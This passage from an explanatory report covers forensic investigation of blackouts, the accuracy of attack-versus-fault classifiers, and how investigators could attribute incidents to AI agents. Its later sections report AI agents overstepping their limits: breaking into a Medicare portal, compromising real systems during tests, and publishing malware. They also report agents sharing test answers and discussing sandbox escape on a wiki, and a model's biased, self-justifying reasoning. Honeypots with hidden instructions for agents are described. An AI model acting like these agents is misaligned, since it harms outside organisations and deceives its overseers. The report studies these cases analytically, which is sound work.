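In August, ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) reported that data collection was nearly complete, but "significant difficulties" with several distributors and generating companies had delayed the original timetable. By October, the panel had more than 300 gigabytes of data, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*.

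Even so, the panel lacked fault recordings from some plants when it finished its final report. WattClarity quotes the panel's warning that some events happened in parts of the system that transmission operators could not fully observe. The panel had to estimate the effect of some plants disconnecting, and said its list of events might omit other losses of generation or demand.

Data collection went more smoothly in Portugal. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination* (2026) reports that the panel received data from the main local distributor and from 19 generating companies, which the final report names. The comparison is a little unfair to Spain, where the cascade began and companies had more to lose from what their records might show.

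The panel's proposals deal mainly with records that exist but arrive late. According to Power Magazine, the panel recommended a permanent, standardised framework for sharing data, so that investigators would not have to negotiate access after each incident. It also wanted grid companies and generators to run joint drills to test whether they could deliver standard forensic data within 24 hours of a major event. PRC-002 allows 30 days, and the faster delivery would give investigators the electrical records while the computer logs still existed.

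Data-sharing rules cannot help when a plant has made no recording. EU law has required fault recorders only at newer plants above a certain size, so an older plant might legally have had no recorder. The Spanish owners' statement that they had no recordings is therefore believable, though the published accounts do not show whether each plant lacked a recorder, had a faulty one or failed to save its data.

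The panel recommended more phasor measurement units to detect oscillations. These would also help investigators see how the grid behaved around such a plant, but would not show which of its relays had operated. The panel also proposed that operators check every unexpected disconnection of a generator, even on a normal day. This could reveal a missing or badly set recorder before the next blackout. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them.

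## How well do algorithms separate attacks from faults?

Investigators could use a program to sort through the records they collect from grid companies, power plants and telephone networks. Researchers have built programs that label simulated grid events as faults, attacks or normal operation, and some are right more than 98% of the time. The programs score lower when the test events differ more from the training events, and none of the studies described here tested its method on a real blackout.

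### Noticing a problem and explaining it

Anomaly detection means finding data that depart from the usual pattern. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (El Mrabet and Ranganathan, 2026), a review of methods for synchronised grid measurements, counts any malfunction as an anomaly, whether or not anyone intended it. An anomaly alarm alone therefore cannot show whether the cause was an intruder or a fallen tree. Santamarta's search for sudden inverter shutdowns in Spain was anomaly detection, so it could not by itself explain the shutdowns.

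A diagnostic program takes measurements, computer logs or both, and returns a label such as "fault", "attack" or "normal". It usually learns from events that someone has already labelled. Real attacks on grids are too rare to provide enough examples, so researchers simulate both the attacks and the faults.

### One small grid, used since 2014

Many of these studies use data from a test bed at Mississippi State University. *Machine Learning for Power System Disturbance and Cyber-attack Discrimination*, a 2014 paper from the university and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, compared several standard machine-learning methods on this data. *Event and Intrusion Detection Systems for Cyber-Physical Power Systems*, a 2015 dissertation by Adhikari, who helped create the data, describes a simulated grid with two generators and two transmission lines. Adhikari produced 10,237 events from 41 scenarios,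 randomly varying the load and the location of faults. The scenarios included short circuits, line maintenance, unauthorised commands to open breakers, disabled relays, and false measurements that imitated a short circuit.

Adhikari warned that grid measurements alone may not be enough to tell a real short circuit from an imitation, because the two can look identical. Maintenance and an unauthorised command can also open the same breakers, but only maintenance leaves an entry in the control panel's log. Combining measurements with logs was critical for recognising attacks.

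According to Adhikari, the best method in the 2014 paper was 95% accurate when choosing among two or three labels and 90% accurate when choosing among 41 scenarios. Adhikari's own method, which first condenses the measurements into a short sequence of grid states, was 96% accurate with two labels and 94% accurate with 45.

A decade later, *An Ensemble Learning Framework for Cyber Attack and Fault Discrimination* (2025) reported 98.44% with two labels and 98.22% with three. An ensemble combines the outputs of many simple models, here decision trees. The framework also compared readings between relays, because a short circuit affects nearby relays more than distant ones, while a slow change in load affects them all similarly.

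Rashid, Hira and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Early, Stay Simple*, got a very different result from the same data. They trained models on nine of the 15 data files, used three to choose between models, and tested on the remaining three. No model scored above 0.45 on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1.

The F1 score for a label such as "attack" combines the share of events labeled attacks that really were attacks with the share of real attacks that were labeled correctly. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Suppose 90 of 100 events are attacks and the rest are faults. A program that labels every event an attack is 90% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.47.

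The gap is probably due mainly to how the researchers divided the data. The 2025 study split the samples within each file at random, so a model could train on measurements very similar to those in its test. Rashid and colleagues never split a file between training and testing. They also used five labels, three of them for different kinds of attack, which is harder than using two or three. But the number of labels probably matters less, because the best method in 2014 could handle 41. The choice of score does not explain the gap either, since the 2025 ensemble's F1 scores were about as high as its accuracy.

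Even that test could have been harder, since every file contains the same 37 scenarios. Rashid and colleagues caution that they did not work out how much of the difficulty came from the division and how much from the false measurements, which are designed to imitate faults.

### Testing on events the model has already seen

*The Wisdom of the Crowd* (Abukhousa, Afroz et al., 2025) compared 12 methods on a simulated small grid with solar panels and a battery. The methods used 18 labels: normal operation, 11 kinds of fault and six kinds of attack. The two best methods were right 99.88% of the time.

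The training recording contained each fault or attack only once, for half a second, at 4,800 samples a second. The researchers randomly set aside about a fifth of the resulting 2,400 samples per event for testing, so the model had trained on a sample taken about 0.0002 seconds before or after almost every test sample. A high score therefore shows that a model can recognise the same event again, but not that it would recognise another event of the same kind.

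Abukhousa and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on a separate six-second recording with five new events, all of types included in the training data. A model could leave a sample unlabeled if its confidence was below 60%. The best neural network labeled 98.8% of the samples and was almost always right. Two tree ensembles labeled only 48.7% and 10.8%, but made no mistakes on the fault and attack samples they did label.

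This caution is a serious drawback in a relay, which must act within a fraction of a second. An investigator has weeks and usually prefers no answer to a wrong one, so the cautious models may be more useful after a blackout than the comparison suggests.

The labels are a bigger problem. Four of the six attack classes involve a wrong ratio in the instruments that scale down current or voltage for measurement. A technician who entered the wrong ratio by mistake would produce the same readings. The model has learned to recognise a wrong ratio, which the researchers chose to label an attack. The disabled relays in Adhikari's data raise the same problem. Neither "fault" nor "attack" would be the right label for the earlier winter-storm example, in which an AI agent entered a wrong relay setting while doing its job.

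*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) measured how much shuffling the data can inflate a score. Its main dataset contained normal operation and five kinds of attack, but no faults. The model's macro-F1 was 0.96 with shuffled data, but averaged 0.88 when the model was trained on earlier data and tested on later data. Even 0.88 may be too high, because each kind of attack came from its own recording, and a model could learn to tell the recordings apart instead of the attacks.

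### Checking readings against the physics

Engineers can also look for false readings without any training examples. In state estimation, a program uses a model of the grid to calculate the voltages that best fit the meter readings. Any large mismatch that remains suggests that a reading or the model is wrong.

Suppose three lines meet at a substation, with 300 megawatts arriving on one and 180 and 120 leaving on the others. If the meter on the 180-megawatt line shows 240 instead, the readings no longer add up. If a fault disconnects that line, the flows change together and still balance. State estimation makes many such checks at once. One of the simulated grids that Hoque and colleagues used had 72 readings for 27 unknown values, so most errors would contradict other readings.

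A mismatch does not prove an attack, because a broken meter can also cause one. Hoque and colleagues confirmed that false readings can be consistent with one another, in which case the mismatch does not grow, so readings that match well may still be false. Investigators should therefore compare readings with records that do not pass through the same instruments or network.

Abukhousa and colleagues note that physics-based methods can separate attacks from faults, but often only into broad categories, and that these methods need an accurate model of the grid. Trained models can give more specific labels but typically need retraining when the grid changes. The study gives no score for a physics-based method, so it does not show which approach is more accurate on the same events.

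Attacks are harder to separate from faults when a grid is already under stress. Ghosh, Naqvi and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory simulated a 68-bus grid in *Isolating Signatures of Cyberattacks under Stressed Grid Conditions* (2024). A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. In the simulation, demand at one bus changed sharply, and false readings began at some sensors five seconds later. The paper's method predicts each sensor's readings from recent data, breaks the prediction errors down into patterns of oscillation, and measures how far each sensor's pattern is from the average.

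The change in demand shifted the patterns across the whole network, and the bus where it happened did not stand out. The sensors with false readings did stand out, but in four of the five kinds of attack they soon blended back in. The researchers attribute this to automatic controls spreading the effects through the grid. It would be a serious problem for an operator watching live, but an investigator with a recording could go back to the moment when the sensors stood out.

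The finding is preliminary. Ghosh and colleagues used their knowledge of the attacks to mark the affected sensors on their charts, and had not yet built an automatic detector or measured detection accuracy. A broken sensor might also stand out, but they report no test of this.

### Comparing logs with measurements

Rashid and colleagues had more success with a dataset from Delft University of Technology, which combines electrical measurements, network traffic and records of the load on the substation's computers. They split the data by whole test runs and used six labels. A tree-based model reached a macro-F1 of 0.87 with network traffic alone and 0.91 with all three sources. A version that added sources only when its prediction was uncertain reached 0.93 while using 57% of the sources on average.

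Network traffic probably did so well because most of the labelled attacks, such as scanning, show up in it. Hoque and colleagues tested detectors on real network traffic containing labelled attacks. The detectors caught 87% to 98% of attacks that changed the traffic pattern, but only 11% to 35% of those that changed the values inside otherwise normal messages. More training can't help a detector recognise an attack if the data lacks the information needed to do so.

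In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study software that coordinates small energy sources such as rooftop solar panels and batteries. They trace a single measurement through successive records as it leaves the field equipment, crosses the network as a message and enters the software, which uses it to calculate commands. Analysts compare the value at each stage with its value at the other stages and with its normal range.

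| What the records show | Suggested cause |
|---|---|
| The field reading, network message and software log agree, but the value is abnormal | Physical fault |
| The field reading differs from the network message, which agrees with the software log | False data |
| A value changes inside the software in a way that its calculations do not explain | Interference with the software's memory |

In one example, the field equipment recorded about 1.16 million for a quantity that both the message and the log gave as 1.43 million. This mismatch suggested that the value was changed on its way to the software. An investigator could explain this reasoning to a court more easily than the combined vote of several hundred decision trees.

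The method is only partly automatic. A program traces which values in the software depend on which others, but an analyst chooses the relevant paths and makes the final judgement. Ahsan and colleagues tested the method on five cases, using events they had constructed, and gave no accuracy score. The method gave the right answer in four cases. In the fifth, which they designed to explore how the method could fail, it wrongly classified a fault as an attack.

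The rules also omit some innocent explanations, such as a defective communications device, which could change a value on its way to the software, or a programming error, which could change it inside the software. The method needs network captures, detailed software logs and a history of normal values, and many organisations do not keep all three.

### How small changes in assumptions can change the answer

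Three of the same researchers, Ahsan, Zhu and Liu, tried to automate the analyst's final judgement. *Bayesian Network-based Reasoning for Assisting the Differentiation between Cyberattacks and Undetected Faults* describes their Bayesian network, a diagram that links findings to possible causes, with a table of probabilities at each point. The network uses these tables to calculate how probable each cause is, given a set of findings. The researchers based the tables on expert judgement. In one table, for example, they assumed a 90% chance that the data really did deviate when a particular pattern appears in the records.

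They applied the network to the first four cases from the earlier study, and it ranked the correct cause highest each time. They then changed some of the assumptions. These are the results for the case in which the true cause was a fault:

| Assumptions | Fault | False data | Memory interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 55% | 31% |
| Some probabilities changed in three tables | 51% | 51% | 35% |
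| One finding treated as uncertain | 52% | 55% | 31% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because the network scores each cause separately. The changes in the second row were modest, such as lowering a probability from 0.9 to 0.7. Two competent experts could easily disagree by that much, yet the changes produced a tie between a fault and an attack. In the third row, the researchers kept the original tables but treated one finding as equally likely to be true or false. False data then scored higher than the true cause.

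The network performed better in the false-data case. Similar changes lowered the score for the correct cause from 68% to 52%, while a fault scored only 21%. Ahsan, Zhu and Liu call this a "drastic failure". That seems too harsh, because the network still ranked the causes correctly.

The network's four correct answers are weak evidence of accuracy, because the researchers built it around the findings from those same cases. The sensitivity test is more useful. An investigator who relies on a Bayesian network should rerun it with every probability experts might reasonably choose and report whether the leading cause changes. If it does, the answer depends more on the experts' guesses than on the records.

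### Water, gas and traffic

Public datasets exist for water systems too. *Using datasets from industrial control systems for cyber security research and education* describes six datasets from industrial systems, including one from a working water-treatment plant and one from a simulated water-distribution network. Students on a university course used the simulated data to compare methods of anomaly detection, but the exercise didn't test whether those methods could tell sabotage from an ordinary fault such as a burst pipe.

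High scores on an older water dataset can mislead. *ICS data sets*, a web page for data from the Mississippi State group, warns of unintended patterns in recordings from a laboratory water tank and gas pipeline. In some cases, the gas pressure had one value during attacks and another during normal operation, so a model could detect the attacks from the pressure alone. The group later produced a new dataset with more randomness, but only for the pipeline.

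PNNL's *Electricity and Gas IDS* includes normal operation, faults and attacks in models of electricity and gas distribution systems, so researchers can use it to test diagnosis in both. None of the classification studies described here uses data from traffic signals. A traffic-signal dataset would need examples of failed lamps, controller faults, power cuts and unauthorised changes to signal timing. Cities that keep detailed signal logs could supply many of the ordinary failures.

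### Why a real blackout would be harder

Each event in Adhikari's data starts and ends with the grid running normally, so models are never tested on a failure that keeps spreading. The test bed did simulate one cascade from an attack to voltage collapse, but only as a separate demonstration. In *Dataset of a Cyber-Physical Detection Tool Evaluated in a Multi-Stage Attack Scenario*, a model detected malicious network messages early in the attack, but the stages were those of an intrusion rather than a spreading power failure.

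In a cascade, most breakers open for ordinary reasons even if sabotage opened the first one. A program that labelled each moment separately could achieve high overall accuracy by correctly returning "fault" hundreds of times, yet still mislabel the one event investigators most need to classify.

Real blackouts also include events that are missing from the models' training data. The natural events in the 15 Mississippi State files are line maintenance and short circuits between one conductor and the ground. According to El Mrabet and Ranganathan, such short circuits make up 70% of grid faults, so about three in ten faults would be of a type not in the files. The Iberian blackout would differ even more from the training data, because its plants disconnected as the voltage rose. In the simulated data, a breaker that opens without the usual signs of a short circuit indicates an unauthorised command.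 A model trained on those data might therefore label the Spanish disconnections as attacks.

Data from a working grid also contain noise, clock errors and lost messages, all of which the 2025 ensemble study acknowledges are missing from its simulated measurements.

Attacks have caused too few real blackouts to show how many attacks a program would miss. Researchers could still measure its false alarms by testing it on utility records of disturbances with well-established ordinary causes. A program that mislabelled 2% of cascades as attacks would raise nearly ten false alarms a year at a utility with 480 cascades a year, like the one in Dobson's data.

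## Could investigators tell an AI agent from a human attacker, or sabotage from an agent's mistake?

A program that labelled every attack correctly would still not show who or what carried it out. Investigators have recognised AI agents in several real intrusions, but the decisive records usually came from an AI company or the attackers' own files, seldom from the systems under attack. An agent's intent is harder to establish. Anthropic had complete records of what its models did in several incidents in 2026, but still had to retract part of its first explanation.

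### What has identified AI so far

Evidence of AI may point to AI-written code or to an agent running the intrusion. Plain automation, in which a script repeats fixed steps, needs no AI.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of an agent at work. In mid-September 2025, the company detected hackers using Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands and write software. Over the next ten days it traced an operation against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not explain how it identified the state.

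Anthropic estimated from the timing and volume of requests that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several a second, which is too fast for a person giving instructions one at a time. Claude also read much more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining them to a human reader. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

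Speed would have been much weaker evidence of an AI agent in a victim's logs than in Anthropic's. Ordinary scanning programs also send many requests a second, so a victim could infer only that the activity was automated. Anthropic already knew that a language model was involved, because the requests were sent to one, so the speed was good evidence that the model was acting without a person directing each step.

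The 80 to 90% figure is less reliable because Anthropic gives no formula for it. If a person spends ten minutes choosing a target and an agent spends four hours searching it, the agent has done 96% of the work, measured by time, but the person made the most important decision. Like the Taiwanese intrusion, this was an attack by humans using AI.

Decoy servers can help investigators identify an agent without the AI company's cooperation. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) describes a project in which the research group Palisade put deliberately vulnerable servers on the internet. The servers contained hidden instructions meant for a language model. A simple script would not understand them, but an agent might follow them and reveal itself. Palisade also timed the responses, since a language model can read and answer a passage faster than a person can.

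In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents, or about one per million attempts. A test that wrongly flagged one in a million ordinary attempts would have produced about eight false alarms even if no agents were present. The true error rate may be much lower, because a script is unlikely to follow a written instruction by accident. Either way, the test found few agents among the attackers at that time. The count is too old to show how common agents were in late 2026, when CISA was responding to "numerous" intrusions that agents had helped to run.

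Later decoys have mostly tried to keep agents busy. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the model behind an attack, reviews two such systems, AgentSnare and AgentTrap. Neither identifies the model or its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. A third system, BlackSea, can gather evidence of the model or harness by running code on the attacker's machine, but an official investigator might need a court's permission. Once investigators identify the model, they know which AI company to ask for logs.

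A decoy on a utility's network could show that an AI agent was there during the week of an outage, but not that the agent caused the outage.

The evidence from Poland is weaker. The Hacker News (2026) reports a suspicion that someone used a large language model to develop the core of LazyWiper, the script that destroyed data at the manufacturing company. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* also says that AI may have generated part of the script. Even if it did, no published evidence suggests that an AI agent ran the attack, and the suspicion does not cover the different program used at the energy sites.

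AI authorship of code is also becoming less useful as evidence, because programmers now use AI for much legitimate work. A maintenance script on a utility's server may well be AI-written. The same caution applies to the scripts in the American advisory on industrial controllers. AI authorship may help investigators connect two copies of a tool, but it is poor evidence of who used the tool or why.

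### What an AI company's logs can add

Provider logs are an AI company's records of what its models were asked to do and what they did. For an agent, they can include the original task, the commands it tried to run, the results it received and any reasoning it wrote. In the earlier example, where the breaker opened at 3:12 a.m., the logs might show whether an agent was using the contractor's account and whether the contractor had asked for the command.

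These logs can also reveal intrusions that the victims missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the earliest incidents happened in April, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions.

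A provider's own search can miss incidents too. Anthropic said in September that it had first searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of individual runs, and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access, and in August it found a fourth incident among them, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

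The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check on it. If it detected only half of such incidents, it would have had about a 6% chance of finding all four. But Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like, so the search may be worse at finding unfamiliar ones.

Provider logs have other limits. Anthropic said in its 2025 report that it could see only how people used Claude. If hackers use models from several companies, each company holds part of the record, and a company that finds nothing has ruled out only its own models. Providers also agree not to store some business customers' requests. Investigators should therefore ask providers early to keep any logs. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that 15 US states demanded that evidence be preserved after OpenAI's agents breached the developer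 platform Hugging Face in July.

Some agents leave no provider logs, because anyone can download an open model's weights and run the model on private hardware without sending requests to an AI company. The best substitute is whatever the operator's computer has stored, such as the 1,400 files recovered in the Taiwanese case. Claude wrote detailed notes on its progress in the 2025 espionage campaign, so a seized computer might hold a similar record. Investigators would need to check such notes, as with the Taiwanese files, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

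*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues for collecting this information so that investigators can find root causes, as they do in aviation. One aviation system sorts causes into unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision and the habits of the organisation. If an agent opened the wrong breaker, the unsafe act would be the command itself. The condition might be an outdated diagram, and the lack of a human check would be poor supervision. The organisation might also have a policy of giving agents access without testing them first. Provider logs would help most with the act and the conditions behind it, while the utility would have to supply evidence about supervision and the organisation.

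### When AI companies have to report an incident

Investigators may not know that an agent was involved until its developer reports it. The main reporting rules differ widely in what they cover and how quickly companies must act.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Duties have applied since August 2025 | Under the code, 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
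| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office, or a suitable public authority in the 24-hour case |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | The state government |

The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI has signed the code. The Next Web notes that the deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, and that the reports go to authorities, not the public.

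The word "irreversible" could exclude most blackouts from the two-day deadline, even though that deadline looks suited to them. If power returns the same evening, a company could argue that the disruption was reversible. The five-day deadline might still apply if the agent had broken into the utility's computers.

California's definition is narrower. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, with the threshold for a catastrophe set at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent could black out a city for an evening without meeting any of these conditions. New York's law follows California's closely but gives companies less time.

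The rules also depend on how much computing power went into training a model, so an agent built on a small model could cause an outage without its developer having to report anything. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's compliance document, uses the legal computing thresholds, but its older safety framework does not.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven design choices, including whether companies report only actual harm or also events that could have caused it. Reports of these near misses would be especially useful to outage investigators, who need to know how often agents interfere with equipment without causing a failure. The three sets of rules concentrate on actual harm, so reports made under them will not provide a good estimate of that rate.

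They are also slow compared with how long electrical records must be kept. A Californian report could arrive 15 days after the developer discovers an incident, but American grid companies only have to keep their fault recordings retrievable for ten days after the event.

### What "deliberate" could mean for an agent

Suppose an AI agent that manages a town's water pumps stops them all on a hot afternoon, and the taps run dry. The agent meant to stop the pumps, so people might call this deliberate, but that doesn't show whether it meant to cut off the town's water.

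The agent may have been following an order from an employee who wanted the town to lose its water. In that case, the event is a human attack using AI, whether or not the agent understood the purpose of the order.

Alternatively, it would be sabotage by the agent if nobody asked for harm but the agent was pursuing a goal that included it. For example, it might have been trying to cut off the town to put pressure on the utility.

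The loss of water could also be a side effect of pursuing another goal. If the utility had told the agent to reduce its electricity bill, the agent might have stopped the pumps because electricity was expensive that afternoon. Investigators would still want to know whether the agent had received low-pressure alarms and kept the pumps off anyway, because ignoring a known danger is worse than failing to foresee one.

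The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, classifies intent by whether an outcome was expected or unexpected in pursuing a goal. For example, it labels ChatGPT's agent spending $31 on a dozen eggs as unintentional. The definition suits that case, but it would put a pump-control agent that expected and accepted a loss of water in the same category as one that set out to cause it.

In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe that Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, had "dangerous coherent goals", but it had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete tasks. An outage caused by such actions could be as severe as one caused by deliberate sabotage, but the remedy would be different. Better limits on the task might be enough for an agent that cuts corners, whereas an agent with a harmful goal of its own might pursue it in other tasks too.

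Investigators often infer a human attacker's aim from the attacker's actions. CERT Polska judged that the Polish attacks were purely destructive and compared them to arson. The attackers used programs that could only destroy data, and Security Affairs notes that they made no ransom demand. Investigators can make similar inferences about an agent. If the pumps restart when electricity becomes cheap, the dry taps were probably a by-product. If the agent finds another way to cut off the town after staff restart the pumps, harm was more likely part of its goal.

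### The Medicare portal and the German wiki

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct one of the best-documented cases. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. On 19 June 2026, after failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

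OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

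A similar delay would badly damage an outage investigation. After 83 days, a grid company's fault recordings could have been gone for more than two months, and its login records might be only a week from deletion.

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or set up continuing access. On this account, nobody ordered the agent to break in; it did so to get data for its research task, and any harm to Medicare was a by-product.

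Calling the breach an accident would be misleading, though, because the agent sought non-public data at two agencies and clearly obtained it on purpose. Companies call such acts "unintended" because the company did not intend them, which leaves open what the agent was trying to do. The description of what the agent accessed also comes from OpenAI. The agency confirmed that the portal had the weakness, but that does not show which files the agent read.

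The wiki case involved many more agents. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages on DSEwiki over six weeks, under 3,700 names. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the German site for software developers had previously received about 20 edits in ten years. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective used the wiki's edit history to rebuild deleted pages.

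The names alone were weak evidence, since anyone can type "OpenAI agent" on a public page. The volume and content of the messages made the claim more plausible, and OpenAI confirmed it. The number of names does not show how many agents took part, because one agent could have used several.

Many of the agents were probably trying to do well in tests. They shared test answers, and Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, citing Reuters, describes the wiki as a springboard for cheating. If so, filling someone else's website with messages was a by-product. But some messages discussed ways to attack the wiki itself, which is closer to a plan that includes harm. Investigators should not attribute thousands of messages from an unknown number of agents to a single aim.

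The wiki's edit history had been public throughout, yet OpenAI confirmed the incident only on 5 September, the day after the researchers and Reuters published their findings. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode misalignment similar to cases it had already shared, and that there was no clear standard for reporting cases that do not look like traditional security incidents.

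The Next Web partly accepts this explanation, because a dormant wiki full of messages does not fit neatly into the EU's reporting categories. The case still matters to outage investigators, because a company may not report an agent's odd behaviour if it looks like a research finding, even though the same behaviour on a utility's network could help explain an outage.

Days later, outside researchers identified 12 more websites that OpenAI's agents had reached, according to Fortune (2026). *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure framework. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had rated two of the new incidents "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them for months. The number of incidents companies have disclosed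 is therefore a minimum.

### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described cases in which Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a form it should not have, or reached restricted data. Some involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal and that it had notified each agency.

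One case shows why investigators need to know an agent's task. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, an action Anthropic counted as unintended. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and left the name and contact fields empty. Anyone reading only the tip might have suspected a hoaxer or a frightened witness.

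Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that a person ordered harm or that Claude was trying to cause it. But the report leaves out details to protect the organisations involved, so outsiders can't check this for each case. Anthropic considered these actions much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September, which have produced better evidence about intent.

### Is a model's recorded reasoning good evidence of its aim?

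Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This record looks like ideal evidence of intent because the model produces it at the time, before anyone has accused it of anything. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* says such reasoning can help investigators identify causes. Anthropic said in September that it trusted chains of thought and a model's answers to later questions more than its other methods, because researchers had the most experience interpreting them.

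A test of Claude Opus 4.7 supports this view. The model was supposed to attack a fictional company, but it attacked a real one with the same name. In its reasoning, it correctly identified the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. Anthropic checked this by resampling, which means rerunning the model from a chosen point after editing the record of events. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its behaviour matched its stated reasoning.

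The case of Claude Mythos 5 supports the opposite view. In another test, the model published a malicious software package on the real internet, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated, which matched the test instructions. In July, Anthropic accepted that the model had believed this, but in September it wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

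Several experiments had changed Anthropic's mind. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual responses that the model had received during the incident. The copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system, but the original model had clearly said the system was real for only about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

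Researchers also paused the record at various points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. It acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% when told its answer was private. When it admitted some risk and was asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. Because the retractions contradicted the admissions, at least some of the answers were not honest reports of what the model believed.

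Anthropic found that the model had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to justify continuing, and had been reckless, meaning willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of its task. It did not conclude that the model had knowingly lied. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity weakly suggested that the model was less certain than its words implied, but Anthropic had less confidence in these results. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal evidence. The harm to outsiders was therefore a by-product that the model had good reason to expect, rather than sabotage.

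The two cases suggest that an agent's recorded reasoning is fairly good evidence of its task and plan, which investigators can compare with its actions. It is much weaker evidence for an excuse, such as a claim that nothing was real. If an agent controlling pumps wrote that low-pressure alarms were probably a drill, investigators should check what else it knew before accepting that explanation.

Investigators can test such an excuse by resampling the agent, which is impossible with a human suspect. They could run the pump agent again with the alarms clearly marked as real and see whether it still stopped the pumps. But simulated responses may not match the original conditions, and an agent restarted halfway through may continue harmful behaviour it has already begun.

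An agent can also behave differently in repeated runs than it did during the event. One of Anthropic's internal research models stopped its attack after realising that the systems were real, but carried on in most of the repeated runs. An agent's actions during an outage may therefore be untypical, and investigators should report both those actions and its behaviour in repeated runs.

Anthropic ran all these experiments on its own models and has an interest in the result. It has agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. Investigators of an outage would need similar access if the agent ran on a company's private model. If the agent ran on an open model, they could download its weights and run the tests themselves, but only if they had recovered the agent's transcript.

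## Which signals would hold up as evidence?

When attacks are rare, even a good detector gives mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 grid disturbance in 1,000 is malicious, and a program flags 95% of the malicious ones and 2% of the rest. Among 100,000 disturbances, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 attacks, but also 1,998 of the 99,900 ordinary events. An alarm would mean about a 4.5% chance of an attack, which is high enough to justify copying the computer logs before they expire but far too low to justify announcing an attack.

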